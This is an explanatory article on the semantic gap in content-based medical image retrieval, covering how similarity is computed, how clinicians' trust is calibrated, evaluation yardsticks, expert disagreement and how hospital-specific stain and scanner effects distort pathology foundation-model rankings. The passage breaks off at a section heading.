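# The semantic gap in medical image retrieval and its effect on clinicians' trust

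## How medical image retrieval works and where the semantic gap arises

A medical image retrieval system takes an image of a patient and returns the most similar images from past patients, usually with the diagnoses those patients received. Computer scientists call the technique content-based image retrieval, or CBIR, because the search compares the images themselves and needs no keywords. Researchers have built such systems for CT and MRI scans, X-rays and microscope images of tissue. They hope that a clinician who is unsure about a new patient will learn from past patients with similar images.

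How well medical image retrieval works depends on what counts as a similar case. Current systems rank past cases with a learned similarity measure, computed from the output of a neural network, and the results often differ from the clinician's judgment of which cases are alike. Researchers call this mismatch the semantic gap. It can put a useless or misleading case at the top of the list, and it affects how far clinicians trust the software and what they do with its results.

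### From query image to ranked cases

A search starts with a query image, which can be a whole picture or a region that the user marks, such as one gland in a biopsy or a patch of scarred lung. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes the remaining steps for SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours), a prototype that Google researchers built for pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples.

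A pretrained neural network turns the query image into an embedding, a list of numbers that serve as coordinates. SMILY's embeddings have 128 numbers, so each image is a point in a 128-dimensional space, and images that the network encodes similarly are close together. The network has already embedded every image in the database. The software finds the stored points nearest to the query's point and shows those images, about 15 to a page, along with the earlier diagnoses. SMILY's database holds tissue images of 300 by 300 pixels and smaller crops of them, so a user who marks a small region searches among crops of similar size.

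"Nearest" usually means ordinary straight-line distance. For a query q and a stored case x with n coordinates each, it is

d(q, x) = √[(q₁ − x₁)² + (q₂ − x₂)² + … + (qₙ − xₙ)²]

Images separated by a small d count as similar, and those separated by a large d count as different. SMILY doesn't use the diagnosis in this calculation. Its general-purpose network was not trained specifically on pathology, and the software attaches the old diagnosis to each result only for display. Other systems first train the network on medical images, which changes where the points fall, but they search in the same way.

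A retrieved case is only as reliable as the diagnosis attached to it. In *Mind the gap*, a review of image retrieval for radiology, Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) argue that each stored diagnosis should be confirmed by tissue, microbiology, genetic testing or a comparable standard, and should have documented follow-up. Without that, they argue, even the closest visual match can mislead.

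### Why clinicians want it

A radiologist with a difficult scan currently asks a colleague, opens a reference book or guesses at search terms, according to a project report on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. The hospital's own archive may hold millions of examinations, but as Spada and colleagues point out, its search function works on the words of the radiology reports, which are often incomplete or inconsistent. A search can therefore miss a case that would settle the question. The problem is worst for rare diseases, because a word search works best when the radiologist already has the name of the disease in mind, while an image search needs only the picture.

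Pathologists have a related need, since much of their work is differential diagnosis, which means telling a disease apart from others that share its features. In prostate cancer, for example, the pathologist assigns a Gleason grade for how severe the cancer is likely to be. Neighbouring grades can look alike, and the grade typically determines whether the patient gets treatment or watchful waiting. Cai and colleagues worked with three pathologists over several months, at first with paper cut-outs of search results and later with working software. The pathologists usually had a hypothesis already. They wanted to ask "what else could this look like?", as one of them put it, and use old cases to check for diagnoses they might have missed.

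So a good result is sometimes a case with a different diagnosis that resembles the query in the features that make the two diagnoses easy to confuse. A system that returned only cases with the correct diagnosis would fail this user. A shared diagnosis is therefore a convenient but imperfect measure of similarity when evaluating a retrieval system.

Spada and colleagues list further uses, including teaching residents, assembling groups of patients for research, and showing the past cases behind an AI system's prediction. Each use requires a somewhat different kind of similarity.

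### The semantic gap in 2000 and now

The standard definition of the semantic gap comes from *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years* (2000), in which Smeulders, Worring and colleagues reviewed 200 references. They defined the gap as a "lack of coincidence" between what a program can extract from visual data and what the same data mean "for a user in a given situation". They blamed most of the disappointment with early retrieval systems on a failure to recognise this gap. Because the meaning depends on the user and the situation, no property of the image alone can close the gap for everybody.

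Smeulders and colleagues also described a *sensory* gap between an object and the information that a recording of it preserves. Their examples were lighting and viewpoint; the medical counterparts are the scanner, its settings and the dyes used to stain tissue. The distinction helps in diagnosing a faulty system, but clinicians cannot see it in the results, because a poor match looks the same whether it comes from the dye or from the system's failure to recognise the disease.

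In 2000 programmers chose the image features by hand. A program would tabulate a picture's colours, measure its texture, trace some outlines and compare the results with those for other pictures. These features could barely express a clinical idea. A radiologist sees a "spiculated mass", a lump with spiky edges that can indicate cancer, but the program detects only intensities and edges. Smeulders and colleagues had observed that the gap is usually smaller in a narrow domain, where images vary in limited and predictable ways, and developers of medical systems narrowed it by specialising in one organ or one type of scan. However, Teodorescu, Racoceanu and colleagues (2008) noted in *Prospective Study for Semantic Inter-Media Fusion in Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval* that the concepts built for one application seldom carried over to another.

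Teodorescu and colleagues tried a different remedy. They added text, and mapped both images and medical reports onto a shared medical thesaurus. They measured mean average precision, which reaches 100% when every relevant case ranks above every irrelevant one. Their starting scores give an idea of how weak hand-made image features were, with 9% for retrieval from images alone and 17% from reports alone.

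Deep learning removed most of the work of designing features by hand, because a neural network finds its own features during training. Spada and colleagues credit such networks with markedly better retrieval and with features closer to clinical meaning. *CBIR and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) counts at least two revolutions in method in the two decades after the review by Smeulders and colleagues, but still takes its definition of the semantic gap from that review. It also shows that one query can have three different sets of right answers, depending on whether the user wants duplicates of the image, other images of the same object or images with the same meaning.

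The source of the semantic gap has changed since 2000. A table of colours cannot represent a fused gland. An embedding can, but the same 128 numbers may also reflect the shape of the cells, the inflammation around the gland, how the laboratory processed the slide and how dark the stain came out. The distance formula then adds up all these differences regardless of their cause. Spada and colleagues criticise current radiology systems for the same problem, because they use a single embedding space that merges every dimension of similarity into one measure. This fixed distance ranks images the same way for every radiologist, though one making a diagnosis cares about the form of the lesion and the confirmed disease, one monitoring treatment cares about change in volume, and one in an emergency department cares about location and urgency.

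The relevant feature can even change within a single case. One of the pathologists told Cai and colleagues, "Maybe you might be interested in the inflammation at one point," and then described wanting the system to look at everything else. In 2019, SMILY's refinement tools gave pathology users something close to a choice of the kind of similarity, by letting them change what counts as similar during a search. Spada and colleagues nevertheless state that no existing system offers clinicians this choice at the time of the search, which may be right for radiology.

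### An illustrative example with two coordinates

A single distance can rank images wrongly even when the embedding contains the right information. Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates. The first records gland fusion, the extent to which neighbouring glands have merged, which matters for grading prostate cancer. The second records stain intensity, which depends on the laboratory. Stain intensity is an irrelevant feature, meaning a visible property that affects the ranking but has no bearing on the diagnosis.

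The query image lies at (0.6, 0.9), with moderately fused glands and a dark stain. The database holds three cases.

| Case | Description | Gland fusion | Stain intensity | Distance from query | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Same grade, another laboratory | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| B | Another grade, same laboratory | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | Excessive fusion, wrong diagnosis | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 |

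Each case differs from the query in only one coordinate, so its distance from the query is that difference. Case A has exactly the query's gland fusion but ranks below case B, because the gap between the two laboratories' stains (0.8) is larger than the gap between the two grades of cancer (0.5). Case A ranks just above case C, and the two would have tied for last place if case A's laboratory had used a slightly paler stain, with an intensity of 0.0.

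Case B would also not satisfy the pathologist who asks what else the tissue could be. That pathologist wants a case of another grade that shares the query's confusing features, but case B shares only the query's dye.

The embedding still records gland fusion in its first coordinate, but the distance calculation gives too much weight to stain. If the software multiplied every difference in stain by a weight w before computing the distance, case A would lie at 0.8w, while the distances to B and C would not change. A would then rank first for any w below 0.625. At w = 0, the distances to A, B and C would be 0, 0.5 and 0.9, which is the order a pathologist looking for the same grade would want.

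Real embeddings are not so easy to repair. Their coordinates are unlabeled, and one visible property can affect many of them, so there is normally no single "stain" number to reduce.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

A pathologist who gets case B at the top of the list might dismiss the system or believe it, and research on automation provides terms for both reactions. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour. A pathologist who tells a researcher that the search results seem dependable is expressing trust, and one who changes a diagnosis because of them is relying on the system. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, since a person may trust a tool and still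 have no time to use it. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and can lead to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust falls short of the capability and can lead to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers. Lee and See add that trust can be too coarse, so that a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. This matters for retrieval because the same software can return excellent cases for one query and poor ones for the next. Calibrated trust in a retrieval system is therefore high when the output is sound and low when it is not, and it cannot be measured by a user's average opinion of the software.

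### How far such systems are in use

At least two companies have brought retrieval products for chest CT to market. Spada and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no commercial CBIR system exists for clinical radiology and that the few prototypes remain in academic settings, which is wrong if taken literally.

One is Siemens Healthineers, whose Similar Patient Search works inside syngo.via, the company's software for viewing scans. According to the 2021 brochure, *syngo.via Similar Patient Search VA20A*, the radiologist draws a region of interest on a lung scan and the software compares it with a cloud database of more than 18,000 annotations, covering over 75 interstitial lung diseases (disorders that inflame and scar the lung tissue). Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, tested a later version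 and called the software commercially available. Spada and colleagues include that study in their table of applications. According to the brochure, however, the search function is not on sale in every country, and the company does not guarantee its future availability. It is unclear whether Siemens still sells it.

The evidence for contextflow, a company that grew out of the Medical University of Vienna, is firmer. The entry *contextflow SERACH Lung CT* (the misspelling is in the original) in beudamed, a third-party copy of the EU's device register, describes the product as a content-based image retrieval application and gives its status as on the market. According to contextflow, Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands built it into its image archive. A successor, ADVANCE Chest CT, carries the CE mark that medical devices need for sale in the EU. Sectra's *contextflow ADVANCE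 Chest CT*, a listing on an online marketplace for radiology software, describes a function that retrieves expert-labelled past cases for a region the user selects. The listing classes the whole product as a detection system, with search as one of three functions, which may be why a review of retrieval systems missed it.

None of this shows that many radiologists search by image. A CE mark shows that a hospital can buy the product, but gives little indication of how often anyone uses the search function. The commercial signs are also modest. *Warum eine Wiener Suchmaschine für Röntgenbilder nach Australien verkauft wurde* (Dax, 2026) reported that the Australian company 4DMedical bought contextflow in June 2026 for about 11.4 million euros in cash plus milestone-dependent shares. The founder Markus Holzer told Dax that raising further investment had been difficult. A flyer that contextflow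 (2026) issued in July 2026 leads with the detection and tracking of lung nodules.

Spada and colleagues' broader claim that retrieval has hardly entered routine care therefore still looks right. They cite a 2024 survey in which 48% of European radiologists reported actively using AI, but they describe those tools as serving detection, classification and reporting. In pathology, they find that the search engines SMILY and Yottixel showed similarity search to be feasible, but that no tool is widely used for diagnosis. The obstacles they name include the shortage of databases with verified diagnoses, the lack of standard measures of retrieval quality and the dependence of similarity on context. They also consider the regulatory path unclear, because current rules mainly suit tools with a yes-or-no output, whereas a retrieval system produces a ranked list of cases. In Europe, contextflow has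 nevertheless met the regulatory requirements.

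## Measuring how well the system agrees with experts

Spada and colleagues argue that a retrieval system has no single accuracy figure, because the right result for a radiologist making a diagnosis can be wrong for one monitoring treatment or reading an emergency scan. An evaluator therefore has to specify the purpose of the search before scoring the results.

Most test sets cannot measure whether a system agrees with experts about treatment response. Spada and colleagues point out that retrieval systems treat each examination in isolation, and that TemMed-Bench, a first benchmark for change over time, covers only pairs of images. Most published scores concern appearance or diagnosis.

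*Testing of the assisting software for radiologists analysing head CT images* (Martynov, Mitropolskii and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial of the search tool SeeMIK with two junior radiologists in Finland. The team did not state the purpose of the search or define relevance, which they assumed would be obvious, and the engineers and radiologists judged relevance differently. The engineers counted images as similar if they contained similar areas and edges. The radiologists also wanted a medical match, which visual similarity does not guarantee because a fresh haemorrhage can look much like some tumours. The two groups also disagreed about text searches. The engineers accepted any study whose records contained the search term, while the radiologists rejected studies in which the term appeared only as a question from the referring doctor.

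### Three yardsticks

The cheapest yardstick is the diagnosis label. A result counts as correct if it has the same diagnosis as the query, so a computer can score thousands of searches without asking anyone. The usual scores look at the first k results:

precision at k = (same-diagnosis cases in the first k) / k

recall at k = (same-diagnosis cases in the first k) / (all same-diagnosis cases in the database)

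Recall is bound to be low when the database is large. If 50 cases match, the first five results can contain at most 10% of them. Many evaluators prefer the hit rate, the share of searches with at least one match in the first k results. Some papers call this recall too, so comparing two systems requires checking which definition each paper uses.

A second measure is expert similarity ratings, where clinicians view the query next to each result and score how alike the two are. The third is whether experts judge a result useful for the decision at hand.

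Measures of agreement can rank two systems in opposite orders. Suppose a pathologist cannot decide between two neighbouring Gleason grades, and the higher one is correct. The database holds 50 cases of the higher grade. One system returns five unmistakable examples of it, with thoroughly fused glands. Another returns five borderline cases that resemble the query, two of the higher grade and three of the lower. The ratings in this table are invented.

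| Yardstick | Five textbook cases | Five borderline cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision at 5 | 100% | 40% |
| Recall at 5 | 10% | 4% |
| Mean similarity rating, out of 5 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Results that help the pathologist decide | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The textbook list has perfect precision but doesn't help the pathologist, who already knows what an obvious case looks like. Images that are very similar to the query can also be unhelpful. Five near-copies of the query, all of the higher grade, would get excellent similarity ratings but would not show how the lower grade differs.

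### Scoring by diagnosis label

Label scoring made retrieval look about as good as automatic classification in a 2018 study. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features*, Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues trained a network to classify magnified images of skin lesions. They used it both to name the most likely diagnosis directly and to retrieve the most similar past images, counting each image's diagnosis as a vote. If 12 of 16 retrieved images were melanomas, the estimated probability of melanoma was 75%.

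For detecting skin cancer they reported the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They also reported how often each method named the exact diagnosis. With 16 retrieved images, the results were:

| Image collection | Diagnoses | AUC, retrieval | AUC, classifier | Exact diagnosis, retrieval | Exact diagnosis, classifier |
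| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDRA (888 images) | 3 | 0.842 | 0.830 | 74.4% | 73.1% |
| ISIC2017 (2,750 images) | 3 | 0.806 | 0.810 | 75.9% | 70.8% |
| Private (16,691 images) | 8 | 0.852 | 0.847 | 62.4% | 64.5% |

Retrieval matched the classifier at detecting cancer in all three collections, but was slightly worse at exact diagnosis in the collection with eight diagnoses. Retrieval also had the advantage of not being limited to the diagnoses used in training. A network trained on three diagnoses can never classify an image as a fourth, but it can still retrieve images of the fourth if the database contains them.

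Ordinary moles make up 64% of the EDRA images, so a program that always answered "mole" would be right 64% of the time, compared with 74.4% for retrieval. No clinicians took part in the study. Tschandl and colleagues suspected that a doctor would do better than a vote count by picking the most relevant examples, and would distrust the system when the results looked nothing like the query, but they tested neither idea. MetaOptima Technology, which offers a visual search tool for skin images, funded the work.

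By 2026, developers could build a retrieval system without training a network on the disease in question. In *Pathology Foundation Models for Training-Free Case Retrieval in Salivary Gland Tumors*, Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues (2026) used pathology foundation models, large networks pretrained on many tissue images and reused to produce embeddings. Their archive held 137 salivary gland tumours in 12 diagnostic categories, all from one institution. They used a region chosen by a pathologist from each case as the query and searched the other 136 cases. Atlas2, the best of the four models, ranked a case from the correct category first in 62.5% of searches, and placed one in the top three in 76.7% and in the top five in 81.3%.

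Those figures are averages over the 12 categories, so a category with two cases counts as much as one with dozens. Melanoma and carcinoid tumour had two cases each, and every model ranked the only possible match first in each search. Those four searches out of 137 account for 16.7 of Atlas2's 62.5 percentage points. Basal cell adenocarcinoma also had two cases, but no model ranked the match first in either search. With numbers this small, the differences in hit rate between the four models were not statistically significant.

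Atlas2's accuracy also depended partly on the pathologist's choice of search region. When a program chose the region, Atlas2's first result was correct only 53.5% of the time. Every slide came from one institution and one type of scanner, so the test could not show whether the system would favour cases from the query's own laboratory in an archive from several laboratories. One of the two researchers who designed the study co-founded Aignostics, the company that provided Atlas2.

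Roesel and colleagues also tested whether users could spot bad matches from the similarity score. The score combines how well a past case covers the parts of the query with how well its retrieved patches match the query in return. Among the top five results, Atlas2's score separated correct from incorrect cases with an AUC of 0.754, meaning that a randomly chosen correct match would score higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one about three times in four. That is well above chance, but the two groups' scores overlapped considerably, so any cutoff strict enough to remove most incorrect matches would also remove many correct ones.

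A buyer also cannot compare products by the similarity scores they display. The smallest model in the study gave the highest average score (1.49) but had the weakest retrieval, while Atlas2 gave the lowest average score (1.34) but had the strongest retrieval.

### Expert ratings and expert disagreement

Two images with the same diagnosis may not look alike to a doctor. *Similarity evaluation between query and retrieved masses using a content-based image retrieval* (Cho, Hadjiiski and colleagues, 2011) compared several similarity measures on ultrasound images of breast masses. A Bayesian neural network was best at classifying the masses, with an AUC of 0.90. But radiologists judged the masses retrieved by straight-line (Euclidean) distance to be more similar to the query, so a developer who chose a measure by its classification score would have missed the better one for finding similar-looking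 masses.

Ratings are also problematic because experts disagree. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, Choe, Choi and colleagues (2024) built a system for chest CT scans of patients with obstructive lung disease, with a database of 600 scans. It compares direct measurements, such as the extent of emphysema and the thickness of the airway walls, which have a clinical meaning, unlike the coordinates of a learned embedding.

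Choe and colleagues tested the system on 50 patients whose lungs had looked stable for about three years, using each patient's later scan as the query and checking whether the system found the earlier one. This is a good test because the earlier scan is close to a known right answer. The earlier scan came first in 40% of searches and in the top three in 60%. The paper reports the top-five count as both 33 and 34 of 50, or about two thirds.

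Two experienced chest radiologists then saw the five results for each query in random order and rated them. A score of 5 meant that all the relevant features were similar, and 4 meant that two or three were. One radiologist gave 53.2% of the results a 4 or 5, and the other gave 76.4% one of those scores. Their weighted kappa was 0.52, which Choe and colleagues describe as moderate agreement.

Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

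κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The correction matters a good deal. Suppose that a 4 or 5 counts as a pass. Two raters who handed out passes at random, at the rates of these two radiologists, would still agree on 0.532 × 0.764 + 0.468 × 0.236, or about 52% of results. The most they could agree on at those rates is 76.8%, if the lenient radiologist passed everything that the strict one passed. That sounds respectable, but it gives a kappa of only (0.768 − 0.517) / (1 − 0.517) = 0.52. (The match with the published kappa is a coincidence. The published figure is weighted, meaning that it uses all five scores and penalises a near miss less than a large disagreement.)

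This kind of disagreement limits how well any similarity measure can match the radiologists' judgments. The strict radiologist passed 133 of the 250 results and the lenient one passed 191, so they disagreed on at least 58. On each of those, a system that gives a single yes-or-no verdict must contradict one of them. Its average agreement with the two radiologists therefore cannot exceed 88.4%, and the true limit is lower if the strict radiologist passed some results that the lenient one failed. A better network would not raise this limit, and an evaluation with only one rater would not reveal it. The choice of rater matters even more because a resident and an expert may need different things from the same list of results.

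Some of the disagreement between the two radiologists looks like a difference in strictness. The strict one passed 74% of first-ranked results and 34% of fifth-ranked ones, while the lenient one passed 88% and 66%. Both gave lower scores further down the system's ranking, and a ranking only has to put results in the right order.

Older experiments on how radiologists perceive similarity support this reading. In *Comparison of the Subjective Similarity for Pairs of Lesions*, Kumazawa, Muramatsu and colleagues used forced choice, in which a radiologist sees two pairs of lesions and picks the pair that is more alike. Rankings built from these choices correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the average of ordinary similarity ratings. The radiologists were consistent even when they compared a pair of breast masses with a pair of nodules on a different type of scan. An evaluator can therefore measure similarity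 well by averaging the judgments of several experts.

An average can still hide cases on which the experts disagree. Muramatsu (2003), in *Usefulness of Psychophysical Measures for Selection of Similar Images*, trained a neural network to predict radiologists' similarity ratings for breast masses on mammograms. The correlation between its predictions and the ratings rose to 0.750 when the network was trained and tested only on 31 cases to which five radiologists had given similar ratings. Dropping disputed cases makes a system look better, but clinicians may well want help with those cases.

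### Judging usefulness

SeeMIK's results show that radiologists can find a system useful even when most of its top results are irrelevant. When the two Finnish radiologists searched with part of an image, they marked only 39% of the first ten images as relevant, but 93% of the searches returned at least one relevant study. Both radiologists reported many irrelevant images in some searches, yet "It is useful" was among the questionnaire statements that received the top score.

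The more informative number depends on how a radiologist uses the list. A radiologist who scans all the results for one good precedent will usually find it, but one who trusts the first result will often go wrong. The numbers are not very reliable, because they come from only 15 searches and the radiologists made a few marking errors. SeeMIK also showed up to five images from each study, so ten images sometimes came from only two studies. Martynov and colleagues concluded that precision at 10 was the wrong measure for images grouped this way.

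A favourable opinion is weak evidence that the tool is useful. To learn whether retrieved cases improve decisions, researchers need a reader study, in which clinicians diagnose a fixed set of cases with and without the tool.

### Relevance from captions and citations

Expert ratings are expensive, and two recent proposals get around the cost by using text that doctors have already written. Wei, Kurtz and Cloppet (2025), in *A Semantically-Aware Relevance Measure for Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval Evaluation*, replace the single diagnosis label with all the medical concepts in an image's caption. They then consult a knowledge graph, a network of concepts in which links mark relations such as "a vein is a blood vessel". For two images with concept sets A and B, the relevance is

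relevance(A, B) = (|A ∩ B| + λ |rel(A, B)|) / |A ∪ B|

The vertical bars denote the number of concepts in a set. A ∩ B contains the concepts that the images share, A ∪ B contains the concepts found in either image, and rel(A, B) contains those that differ but have a direct link in the graph. The weight λ is 0.5, so a related concept counts half as much as a shared one.

Suppose one caption yields CT, liver and veins, and another yields CT, liver and blood vessels. The images share two of four concepts, so a plain overlap score would be 2/4 = 0.5. Veins and blood vessels are directly linked, so each adds half a point, and the relevance rises to (2 + 0.5 × 2) / 4 = 0.75. To score a whole result list, Wei and colleagues add up the relevance of each result, giving lower ranks less weight, and divide by the total for the best possible list.

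Wei and colleagues' measure gives partial credit, which is an improvement on all-or-nothing labels, but the evidence for it is thin. In their test, it was only slightly better than plain overlap at picking out images of the same organ and scan type (90.65% against 90.03% precision at 5 for organ and scan type together). They did not compare it with clinicians' judgements. The captions in their test contained only 3.4 concepts on average, and the measure cannot count a feature that the caption omits.

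Differential diagnosis poses a further difficulty, because the clinician may want to see a similar-looking disease from the same broader category. Two diseases in the same category are usually linked to it but not to each other, so they earn no credit at the published setting. Wei and colleagues tried counting concepts two links apart, which also improved on plain overlap as long as the weight was not too high.

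In *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports*, Shmueli, Bressem and Hope (2026) start from a different kind of expert judgement. Doctors who publish a report on an unusual patient often cite earlier reports of similar patients. But a citation does not always mean the patients are similar. One report of a pituitary tumour cited a report of testicular cancer because both discussed writing case reports with ChatGPT. Shmueli and colleagues therefore had language models work out why one report cites the other, write and answer questions comparing the two patients, and then match the figures by their captions. Only about 40% of the linked reports produced a match. The dataset contains 86,144 pairs of images from 56,013 case reports, and each pair is meant to share a scan type, a body region and a type of abnormality.

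The models used only text, so the pairs are not biased towards any particular image network. A medical physicist and a resident physician checked 163 of the pairs and agreed after discussion that 90.2% matched. Their kappa before discussion was 0.70. The ten clear errors all concerned the scan type or body region, not the diagnosis.

The pairs suit an evaluator whose purpose is diagnosis. They exclude matches between different types of scan, such as a CT and an MRI of the same kind of lesion, and they do not capture similar responses to treatment. They are also incomplete. Two images can be alike even if neither report cites the other, so a system can retrieve a similar image and get no credit for it.

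Counting only listed matches as correct seems to understate how good the results are. Given a query image and a short description of the finding, Shmueli and colleagues' retrained model placed a listed match in the top ten for 43% of searches. Bressem, a radiologist, then reviewed the top five results for 17 heart and blood vessel scans, ignoring whether the pairs were on the list. He found at least one result with the right diagnosis for 12 of the 17 (71%), even though he looked at half as many results per search. Seventeen searches in one specialty are not enough to establish how large the undercount is.

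## Finding the irrelevant features that drive the ranking

An agreement score shows how often a system retrieves the wrong cases, but fixing the system also requires knowing why those cases ranked high. In pathology, the best-documented cause is where the image came from. In the two-coordinate example, a case from the query's own laboratory outranked a better match from another laboratory, and researchers have measured the same effect in real embeddings.

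### How the hospital gets into the embedding

Most pathology foundation models learn without diagnosis labels. For example, the network may have to match altered copies of the same image or fill in hidden parts. Any property that distinguishes one image from another can help with such a task, including many that have nothing to do with disease. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) lists the main sources of these irrelevant differences. Laboratories differ in how they preserve tissue, how thickly they cut it and which batches of dye they use, while scanners differ in colour response, resolution, compression and image processing.

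This explains why an embedding contains information about the hospital, but not why that information would outweigh signs of disease. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) suggest that the reason is shortcut learning, the tendency of neural networks to use features that are easy to extract even when others are more predictive. For example, a colour cast covers the whole image, while the cells that mark a tumour may fill only a small part of it.

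Kömen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the source of an image from its embedding alone. They kept the organ and disease the same within each dataset so that the classifiers could not use either to identify the source. On lung cancer images from five hospitals and tissue banks, the classifiers were more than 90% accurate for most of the nine foundation models. On lymph node images from two Dutch hospitals, they were almost perfect.

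The experiment on distances matters more for retrieval, because a classifier can pick up a faint signal that hardly affects distances. Kömen and colleagues took a tumour patch and measured how far other patches lay from it in four of the models. Tumour patches from the other hospital were about as far away as normal patches from the same hospital. They concluded that nearest-neighbour search, which is what a retrieval system does, is ill-posed on images from several hospitals.

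They also trained classifiers on tumour patches from one hospital and normal patches from the other, then swapped the hospitals for the test. Accuracy fell from above 90% with balanced training data to below chance. Hospital and diagnosis can be correlated in a retrieval archive too. If one referral centre supplied nearly all the cases of a rare sarcoma, any query from that centre will tend to bring up sarcomas.

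### Why a test within one hospital hides the problem

When every image has the same stain and comes from the same scanner, those properties add almost nothing to the distances between images. If all the cases in the two-coordinate example had a stain intensity of 0.9, gland fusion alone would decide the ranking and the system would look excellent. The salivary gland study by Roesel and colleagues had this weakness. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) notes that many studies still test foundation models on data from a single institution.

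Classification tests can also hide the problem, because a classifier trained on embeddings can learn to give the stain little weight, much as w did in the example, while a plain distance counts everything. A model that classifies well across hospitals may therefore still retrieve poorly across them. This difference may explain why *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* (Chai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a more encouraging result. The study tested seven AI models on soft tissue tumours and found several fairly robust to changes of stain and scanner, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

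### The triplet test

Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, designed a test that sets tissue directly against source. They call the resulting benchmark MOSAIC. Each question uses three small images, or tiles:

1. The reference is a tile of known tissue, such as tumour from hospital A.
2. The right answer is a tile of the same tissue from somewhere else, such as tumour from hospital B.
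3. The wrong answer is a tile of different tissue from the reference's own source, such as normal tissue from hospital A.
4. The software embeds all three tiles and measures two distances. The model passes if d(reference, right answer) is smaller than d(reference, wrong answer).

Guessing would score 50%, and a ranking that depended only on the source would score 0%. A score far below 50% therefore suggests that the source influences the ranking. A model that scores 18% has placed the wrong tissue closer in 82% of the triplets.

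MOSAIC has 13,800 triplets from six datasets of breast, bowel and lung tissue. In 8,400 of them, the right answer comes from another slide or another institution. In the rest, which serve as a baseline, all three tiles come from one source. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 models: five pathology foundation models, six general-purpose image encoders and six multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. The language models received the three tiles and a written instruction to name the candidate more similar to the reference.

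The table gives the lowest and highest score in each group. In the first three datasets, "different source" means another slide, and in the last three, it means another institution.

| Dataset | Pathology models, same source | Pathology models, different source | Language models, same source | Language models, different source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HER2ST (breast) | 70–74% | 44–46% | 62–71% | 53–57% |
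| CCTGS (bowel) | not reported | 55–72% | not reported | 64–75% |
| TIGER (breast) | not reported | 19–23% | not reported | 35–46% |
| CAMELYON16 (lymph node) | 76–85% | 40–64% | 69–82% | 56–73% |
| TCGA (lung) | 63–69% | 18–44% | 60–72% | 47–59% |
| BEETLE (breast) | 86–91% | 45–57% | 75–86% | 50–58% |

The most worrying result for anyone building a shared archive is on TCGA (The Cancer Genome Atlas), a public collection of tumour slides from many institutions. All five pathology models fell below chance on it when the right answer came from elsewhere. H-optimus-0 dropped from 68% to 18%, and when the reference was normal tissue from the Mayo Clinic, the model ranked the right tile first in only 2 of 100 triplets. Midnight, which was trained only on TCGA slides, scored 36%, so training on the collection did not prevent the problem.

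TIGER's triplets cross only from one slide to another, so an archive can have this problem even if all its slides come from one hospital.

The language models did better overall, though less consistently than the paper's title suggests. On CAMELYON16, the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, scored 73% against 64% for Midnight, the best pathology model, but three of the six language models scored below Midnight. On BEETLE, the two groups' best scores were nearly equal, at 57.9% and 56.5%. On TIGER, every language model scored below chance, so their answers also followed the slide more often than the tissue. On HER2ST, DINOv2, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, did not differ significantly from the best language model.

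All six language models were inexpensive, at no more than 50 cents per million input tokens (the units of text and image data that providers charge for), and stronger ones may well score higher. But a language model cannot easily replace the distance calculation, because comparing a query with every image in a large archive would take far too many requests. It could re-rank a shortlist, but if the embedding has filled that shortlist with cases from the query's hospital, better matches from other hospitals will be missing from it.

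Zhang and colleagues also compared two instructions. In one, they asked only which candidate was more similar. In the other, they asked for biological similarity, named cell shape and tissue architecture as the criteria, and told the model to ignore stain intensity and imaging artefacts. On CAMELYON16, the fuller instruction raised Gemini 3 Flash from 66.8% to 70.5% and GPT-5 Nano from 55.5% to 59.0%. On HER2ST, Gemini 3 Flash improved by 3.9 points and GPT-5 Nano by 1.0. The gains are small (3.7 points is about 15 triplets out of 400), and the paper reports no significance test for them, but all four are in the same direction. They are evidence that a user can state the criteria for similarity in words, which a fixed embedding distance does not allow.

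MOSAIC uses tissue labels to define the correct answers, and no pathologist judged the triplets. The labels are coarse. In CAMELYON16, a tile counts as tumour only if more than half of it is tumour, so a tile that is 40% tumour counts as normal. A pathologist might reasonably disagree with some of the answers marked correct. Coarse labels also lower the scores within one source, so the fall between the columns is better evidence than any single score. The labels also don't include grade, so a model could get every triplet right and still be useless for telling neighbouring Gleason grades apart.

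### The robustness index and PathoROB

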